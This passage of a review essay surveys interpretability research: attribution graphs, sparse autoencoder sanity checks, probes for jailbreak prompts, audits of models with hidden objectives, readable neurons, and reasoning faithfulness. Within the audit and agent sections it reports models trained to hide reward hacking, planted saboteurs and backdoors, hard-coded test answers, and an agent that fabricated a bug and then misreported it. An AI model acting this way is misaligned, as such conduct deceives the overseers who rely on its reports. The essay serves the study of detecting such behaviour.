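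Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of puzzles in which a model got both the original and an altered version right. Mistral-7B got both right in 35% of pairs when the facts came first, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of the answers they analysed may therefore have been lucky guesses, and they didn't try to explain the wrong ones.

### Code and agents

Researchers have traced the mechanisms behind only small parts of programming. Gao and colleagues found circuits for quotation marks and brackets in sparse models trained on Python. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes the line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, while other features detect that a multiplication follows and pass the 9 on to it. The Jacobian lens also showed Sonnet 4.5 representing a bug in code it was reading. But this doesn't explain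 how the model found the bug, and repairing a bug takes more than detecting it.

The workspace paper also includes an experiment on long agent transcripts. In each of 27 cases, an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and created one by editing the code. Haiku 4.5 then wrote a progress report in the agent's place. Graders scored the dishonesty of these reports at 0.25 on average, where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real.

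The researchers then trained the model to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Its score fell to 0.07, although the test never asked for a reflection. After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" while the model read the transcript. Removing 176 directions of this kind raised the score to 0.22, but removing them from the untrained model had no effect. This is good causal evidence about one property of a short report at the end of a long task, but the experiment didn't examine how the agent searched for bugs or edited the code.

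### Two or three steps, and tasks that take a week

The behaviours with the clearest explanations are all very short:

| Behaviour | Model | Output | Unwritten steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One word | Two, and a shortcut |
| 36 + 59 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One number | Two parallel paths, then combined |
| Rhyming line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Seven words | Choice of the last word |
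| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | One number | Three |
| Logic puzzles | Four open models | True or false | One or two |

When Anthropic published its graphs of Haiku in March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, it was about a working week. Over the same period, the longest chain of unwritten steps in these examples grew from two to three. The comparison is crude, because an agent's week of work consists of many short computations with written text and tool results in between. Understanding each short computation, and how the text connects them, might be enough to understand the week's work.

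That would take many graphs, because an attribution graph explains one token and attempts in Nvidia's reinforcement learning could run to 64,000. At a minute per graph, a researcher working 40 hours a week would need about 27 weeks for one attempt of that length, and if Anthropic's success rate held, three quarters of the graphs would give no satisfying account. Most tokens in a program are routine, so the researcher could skip them and examine the important choices, such as which of two possible causes of an error the agent investigates. But such a choice may depend on an error message thousands of tokens earlier, and attribution graphs don't explain why the model attends to it.

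## Controlled tests of the interpretability tools

A feature's label can be easy to understand and still be wrong. If the texts that activate a feature most are all about cars, it will probably be labelled "cars", even though it may also respond weakly to boats or have no effect on the model's output. A sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will also contain some that match a given concept by chance.

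Researchers can check for such mistakes by testing a tool on cases where they already know what it should find. It should detect a rule or goal that researchers have planted in a model, and it shouldn't find anything that looks learned in a network with random weights. They can also test whether the tool does better than a simpler method on the same task.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

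In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread as the originals. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features, then used the labels to judge which tokens each feature was active on. More correct judgments gave a higher score.

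In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores dropped almost to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. In an ordinary random network, a given token always starts with the same vector, so the autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever that token appears. The label for such a feature is correct and easy to check, but the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

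A random network can even get a higher average score than a trained one. Suppose labels for single-word features score 0.9 and labels for abstract features score 0.8. A trained network with equal numbers of each would average 0.85, while a random network with only single-word features would average 0.9.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained models, features in later layers became less tied to particular tokens, which didn't happen in random ones. The study undermines the use of average label scores as proof that an autoencoder has found learned computation, but it doesn't show, and the researchers don't claim, that every feature is meaningless. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter notes that the three features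 sampled from random networks in the paper's appendix each responded to a single token. The commenter accepts the result but attributes part of it to the scoring method.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data. They made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Three found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

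One test on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose feature directions had to stay near random starting values. The labels for the restricted kind scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary kind. The restricted kind was also at least as good for editing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

The directions kept "near" their starting values could still move a lot. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values, which still lets a direction reach an overlap of 0.6 with a learned one. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02. Fixing the directions completely lowered the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and the share of variation in the activations that one design accounted for fell from 85% to 58%. Learning the directions therefore does help, but a test of how well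 a single feature identifies a topic did not detect the difference, since fixed and learned directions both scored 0.70.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds the opposite control, an artificial autoencoder built to have the correct features. If a benchmark doesn't rank it above autoencoders with random weights, the benchmark is at fault.

### Linear probes for harmful requests

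In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect users who ask for something harmful. They compared them with a simpler method, a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples.

They trained both methods on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

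The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. The best single autoencoder feature did worse even on the training data. Combinations of up to 50 features could fit the training data nearly perfectly but did worse than the probe on the new prompts.

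The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction left out useful information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC lower on the new prompts.

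The autoencoder did help the researchers find flaws in their data. One of its best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, which probably also improved the linear probe, so the comparison understates the autoencoder's usefulness. But Smith and colleagues note that a parallel study found such flaws by reading the texts on which a linear probe was most active.

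Sam Marks of Anthropic disputes what the experiment tests, arguing that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not beat a probe, because the dataset makers' definition of "harmful" need not be a simple combination of those concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so if probes can do it and autoencoders can't, that still counts against autoencoders. Another commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, rather than whether a prompt fits a human category.

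Other comparisons have mostly favoured simple methods too. Autoencoder features rarely won across the many datasets in the parallel study. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects that using the same layer for every task is unfair, since a concept may be easy to read from a few features in one layer but not in another. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that feature-based detectors of prompts about biological weapons can compete with those built on raw activations, but recommends considering raw activations where accuracy matters most. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple methods also beat sparse autoencoders at steering, or pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept.

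### Searching for a hidden objective

Detecting harmful requests starts with a known concept, but an auditor may have to find a problem that nobody has described yet. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers and to conceal this objective. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

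The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, so their success doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed. Some of these teams used sparse autoencoders, but Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, was a good alternative. Semantic search doesn't require access to activations, but it requires the training data, which outside auditors rarely get.

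Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and people can't play the same game twice. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI agent that can repeat it as often as needed. With chat, data search and interpretability tools, the agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents and used another process to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success 43% of the time, so either the combining process must have lost some correct answers or the runs must have repeated each other's mistakes.

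Both semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to the agent's success. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools more broadly, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had been given one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

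| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a second model | 58.0% |
| The model's predictions of what a user would write, on prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, from a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A vector added to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

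The three best tools didn't examine the model's internals. Of those that did, the best were activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and another kind of steering. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little.

The tools' effect depended heavily on how the models were trained. On models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Future models with hidden goals may not resemble the easy cases, because narrow training leaves traces in the activations that a goal acquired in ordinary training might not.

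A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. One model hard-coded the expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another case, features about AI regulation led the agent to the right topic, and it succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with generated openings.

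A failed audit is informative only if the model has the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Seven passed, and the paper's method, which fine-tunes only a limited set of parameters, worked on all of them. The success rates in the table come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama.

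Tests of auditing also need harmless models, because an auditor who flags every model will catch every saboteur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two harmless versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, a result that coin flips would produce one time in 32.

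The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they barely affected averages taken over thousands of others. The audit relied on the models' behaviour, not their activations, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Researchers can also score an explanation by how well someone can use it to predict new cases. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) formalises this for prediction models in general. It builds a predictor from each explanation alone, then measures the predictor's accuracy on inputs that weren't used to produce the explanation.

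In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to 720 small language models with planted rules. Each model read ten facts about a case and answered yes or no using a rule that depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might disobey its supervisors only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none.

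GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's answers, in most cases with the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The tool could help only if it added something to what GPT-5.1 already had. For the best possible predictor, the researchers proved that

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool adds about the model's answer, beyond the ten examples, the model's own explanation and the new case. If I is zero, so is the gain.

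When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, gradients improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one part of the input changed slightly. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. According to the researchers' analysis, these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, while gradients reflected which of those facts affected the decision.

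The autoencoders and transcoders in this test came from a public collection made for the original Gemma 2 2B, before the researchers added the rules. These tools may have had no features for the new rules, so the result is weaker evidence about tools trained on the model under study.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated investigator looked for odd responses, then edited the prompt to find the cause, sampling 30 responses after each edit to measure whether the behaviour had changed. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because the names of a function's parameters had misled it.

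Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict these results. It saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also query an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than without them, even though the researchers had picked the tools because they had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models.

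The tools helped in some cases. For the coding error, one correctly reported that the model thought it was generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum. In other cases, the output was misleading or left out what mattered. The output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which Opus could already see in the conversation, but almost never mentioned that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

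Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these behaviours were simple, and that anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly. Anthropic mainly uses such tools where no direct test is available, for example to judge whether a model knew it was hiding misconduct. Even there, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only "suggestive evidence". They had more success training models on the results of the experiments. Those models became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including with a kind of prompt absent from the training data.

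### Uses that have passed a fair comparison

Linear probes have had the clearest success, in detecting a known property when labelled examples are available. But a probe is a classifier, and Marks doesn't count it as interpretability unless someone also examines the direction it has learned. Gradients produced a small gain in a narrower test on planted rules. Sparse autoencoders have not yet shown a consistent advantage over simpler methods at detection, steering or predicting behaviour.

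This is consistent with the edit that made Haiku answer "Sacramento", which showed that the features affected Haiku's output. The comparisons test whether an investigator who doesn't yet know the answer learns more from the tools than from methods that take fewer resources, and a feature can have a real effect even when the tools offer no such advantage.

The tools are easier to justify when people use them to generate ideas and then check those ideas. The question-mark feature was useful because the researchers could confirm the problem in their datasets within minutes, and a wrong idea would have wasted little of their time. When nobody can independently check an idea, such as a claim about what a model intended, a wrong one does much more harm, and no comparison has yet shown how often the tools produce one.

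## Whether single neurons can be read

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders because a model's own neurons seem too muddled to study directly. If the neurons are readable after all, researchers can do without these extra networks and the errors they introduce. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons are readable. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view.

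### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The case against reading single neurons began with InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. One of its neurons responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Cammarata, Olah and others published another example from the same model, where the signal for a car seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons.

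Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

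### InceptionV1 revisited

Cammarata now thinks that both examples from InceptionV1 were mistakes. To see what a neuron responded to, researchers used to have a program adjust an image to maximize the neuron's activation. The model's training images included many cats and dogs, so these artificial images picked up whiskers and fur even if the neuron didn't detect animals, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology site Leiphone's account of the essay.

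Cammarata's team kept the artificial images closer to real ones and also looked at what pushed the cat-and-car neuron in the negative direction. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push it in the negative direction. The "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and look symmetrical, as cars often do.

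The team also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. This is better evidence than the new interpretations of two neurons in the original model, because it suggests that a flawed design, rather than a shortage of neurons, made the original's neurons hard to interpret.

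Leiphone reports that in another experiment, Cammarata directly tested the effect of a shortage of neurons by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the model from scratch. All ten were readable, but each covered more. For example, one combined ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two handled round shapes.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features shared space only if they were rarely active, and otherwise the network dropped the less important ones. Curves and round shapes appear in a large fraction of photographs, so the theory may not predict much sharing in this layer.

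Whether neurons are readable can also depend on the age of the design. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an image model from 2012, and found that its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than its neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that newer architectures have made models more legible, but if legibility depends on architecture, each new one needs its own check.

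### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

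People can link almost any two ideas by a chain of associations, so a plausible explanation of a neuron in a trained model is weak evidence. Following the neuron through training is a much better test, because it shows whether the intermediate stages appear in the expected order. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held in every case the team has checked. A useful control would be to pair meanings from different neurons at random and count how often raters find an equally convincing link.

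### Poles and the 90% estimate

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, both computed from the vector x at the current position:

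activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights. The function SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the left factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3, the activation is 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, the gate is closed, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u · x. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so a positive activation pushes the stream towards w and a negative one pushes it away.

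Counting poles makes a network look cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and a neuron's two jobs may be unrelated. The simplest toy model of superposition stored two unrelated features as the positive and negative values of one number, which would look perfectly clean if counted by pole. Poles are still a sensible unit for someone reading a network, since the sign of an activation is always visible.

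The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting weaker activations therefore adds meanings, though Cammarata finds that these are mostly related. When only strong activations were counted, about 97% of the neurons in some small samples had no arbitrary mixtures of meanings.

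The result depends on the layer and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. It also depends on mistakes in the tools. One tool listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise. The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on a single scale either, because the models, the tools, the unit and the standard all changed.

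Even if the 90% figure were correct, it wouldn't settle whether networks use superposition. The remaining neurons could mix features for other reasons, such as the network representing some features nonlinearly, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network could also use superposition even if each neuron had a clear main job, because combinations of neurons could carry further features. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much such combinations matter, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

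### Predicting a neuron from its description

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits its feed-forward blocks into smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept only the 320 most strongly activated ones on each token and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

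That is a small rise for removing 92% of these activations, but it isn't negligible. On OpenAI's recent loss of 0.76, a 2.9% rise would be 0.022, about as much as the company's loss fell in a year before February 2026. An average can also hide large errors. For example, an average loss of 1 rises by 2.9% if the loss on one token in 100 goes up by 2.9 and the others stay the same. The model would then give the right token a probability 18 times lower in those places, which might be where it makes an important choice.

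Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and how later neurons used it. They sorted each neuron's activations by these connections into groups called modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare mode for tornadoes. This method defines a neuron's job by how the network uses it, so the result depends less on whether a person finds the texts similar. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

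AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A language model that had read the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
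- Text written from the description made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A judge with that accuracy would also raise many false alarms in practice. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't, the judge would flag about 51 passages in 1,000, and about 50 of them would be wrong. The simulation is a stricter test, since it has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token and its errors affect the model.

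Near misses would make the detection test harder. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes how to choose them for neurons that respond to code. To find a neuron for "for" loops, researchers show the model examples of such loops and measure how much each neuron responds. But a neuron may respond to the word "for" wherever it appears, so the paper's method also includes texts in which the word has another role, and measures how each neuron behaves on ordinary code. Earlier studies rarely took either precaution. This matters because labels in Heap and colleagues' random networks scored well for features that responded only to single words.

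Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Earlier work also supports this idea. Nine months before Goodfire's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They also built a method for tracing circuits from neuron to neuron. The contributions of a feed-forward block's neurons add up to exactly the block's output, so a graph made of neurons needs no error nodes for the block, unlike Anthropic's graphs of transcoder features. The graph still has to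 handle attention separately.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts for a single reason that is clear only from its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention "John".

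Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so if that vector promoted both "John" and "tulip", the neuron would add both whenever it fired. They found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

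Cammarata's 90% is about what a pole does across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap's 1% is about what a neuron contributes in one case. The 1% therefore can't be subtracted from 100% and compared with the 90%, and it doesn't estimate how many neurons are polysemantic. Both figures are evidence against the idea that networks mix concepts arbitrarily.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how a model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so no single neuron stored it. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore read the individual neurons, but would still have to find many of them to remove or correct the fact.

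### Detection, steering and auditing

If neurons are readable, they should be useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, just as sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes in Google DeepMind's test. But choosing neurons this way requires no labelled examples, so a developer could use them to look for a problem before collecting any.

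The neurons did better at steering, where adding their output vectors to the activations changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Sparse autoencoders did worse at steering in *AXBENCH*, where simpler methods beat them.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only after a secret trigger. The comparison requires the weights of both models. It is also easier when the behaviour comes from short, narrow training, as in these test models, so it may not reveal a problem that developed gradually in pretraining.

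They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. A low score on questions about the subject can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer gives access to it. Most of the methods they tested appeared only to hide the knowledge, and examining the neurons helped show how. Testing the answers alone would have missed this, so even a partial view of the mechanism can be useful.

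### Larger models use more neurons per token

Goodfire measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and counted how many neurons each model had to keep.

In all four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons among experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold.

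| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the descriptions of those 286,000 neurons at one second each would take about 79 hours, or two working weeks, for a single token. By this measure, larger networks are harder to read, even if every description is right.

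Part of the rise may come from the method. Larger models have a lower loss, so the permitted error of 2.9% is smaller in absolute terms, at 0.058 for a loss of 2 compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3. The method also keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which do not always have the most effect on the output. Choosing neurons by their effect, as Arora and colleagues do when they trace a circuit, might leave far fewer to read.

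inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out part of the model. Each layer has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. With these neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the neurons compete for a place, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry will seem specific to chemistry, even if that selectivity comes from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet checked Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not hold there.

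### Readable parts and an unexplained whole

Some people called Cammarata's essay a major moment in the history of science, while others dismissed it. *Media Monitor* relays three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far.

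Potts sees value in the field, and argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that deep causal theories always prove useful in the end. Potts also calls for research on problems that matter. These comments came before the November papers, which have since replaced much of the hunch with measurements. But the measurements barely address the rest of Potts's objection, because the difficult problems concern how the neurons work together.

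Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles that someone can describe, while Hilton's 0.01% is a guess about how much of the computation anyone can explain. There is no agreed unit for measuring how much has been explained, so Hilton's guess mainly means that most of the work remains.

In the network that adds modulo 113, a neuron with frequency 14 responds most strongly to numbers spaced about eight apart. That description is short and correct, and it predicts when the neuron fires. But descriptions like this of every neuron wouldn't be enough to tell that the network adds by rotation. To find that out, Nanda and colleagues also had to work out how the neurons combine and how the last matrices turn the result into an answer.

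Neurons in a large model can combine in a very large number of ways. If 320 neurons matter in one layer and 320 in the next, there are 102,400 possible connections between them, and attention can bring in neurons from every earlier position. Small differences in strength can also change the result. Suppose a model refuses a request when three neurons together contribute more than 10. Contributions of 4, 4 and 3 lead to a refusal, but 4, 4 and 1.5 don't, even though the same three neuron descriptions apply to both requests.

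inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate by labelling neurons. That would show whether Cammarata is right about the parts, but Hilton and Potts could accept a figure of 90% without changing their minds. A measurement that separates the two sides has to test many descriptions at once.

Researchers could extend Tigges and colleagues' simulation by replacing the activations of one neuron, then a layer, and finally all the neurons with values predicted from their descriptions, and measuring how fast the loss rises. If the descriptions capture the computation, the errors should mostly cancel out or stay small. If important information lies in exact activation strengths and combinations, the model should fail long before the last neuron is replaced.

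The current 73% would not be enough. If a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 10 when all its neurons are deleted, simulated neurons that recover 73% of the difference would bring the loss down to about 4.2. The model would then be as uncertain as when choosing among 64 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for the original.

The choice of text matters as much as the number of neurons. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and prompts whose patterns the model must learn on the spot. If the descriptions gave no advantage over just reading such prompts, they would be of little use for anticipating new failures, even if they fitted ordinary text well.

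## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning without neuron descriptions or a second network. If a coding agent writes that a test fails because a list is empty, and then adds a check for empty lists, the text appears to explain how it found the bug.

This explanation can fail in two ways. The model may leave out what decided its answer. Suppose a user mentions that their boss blames the database, and this leads the model to blame it too. The model might then write three paragraphs of technical argument without mentioning the boss. Or the model may take the deciding steps inside its layers and never write them down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it inferred Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer.

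### Experiments with hints

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

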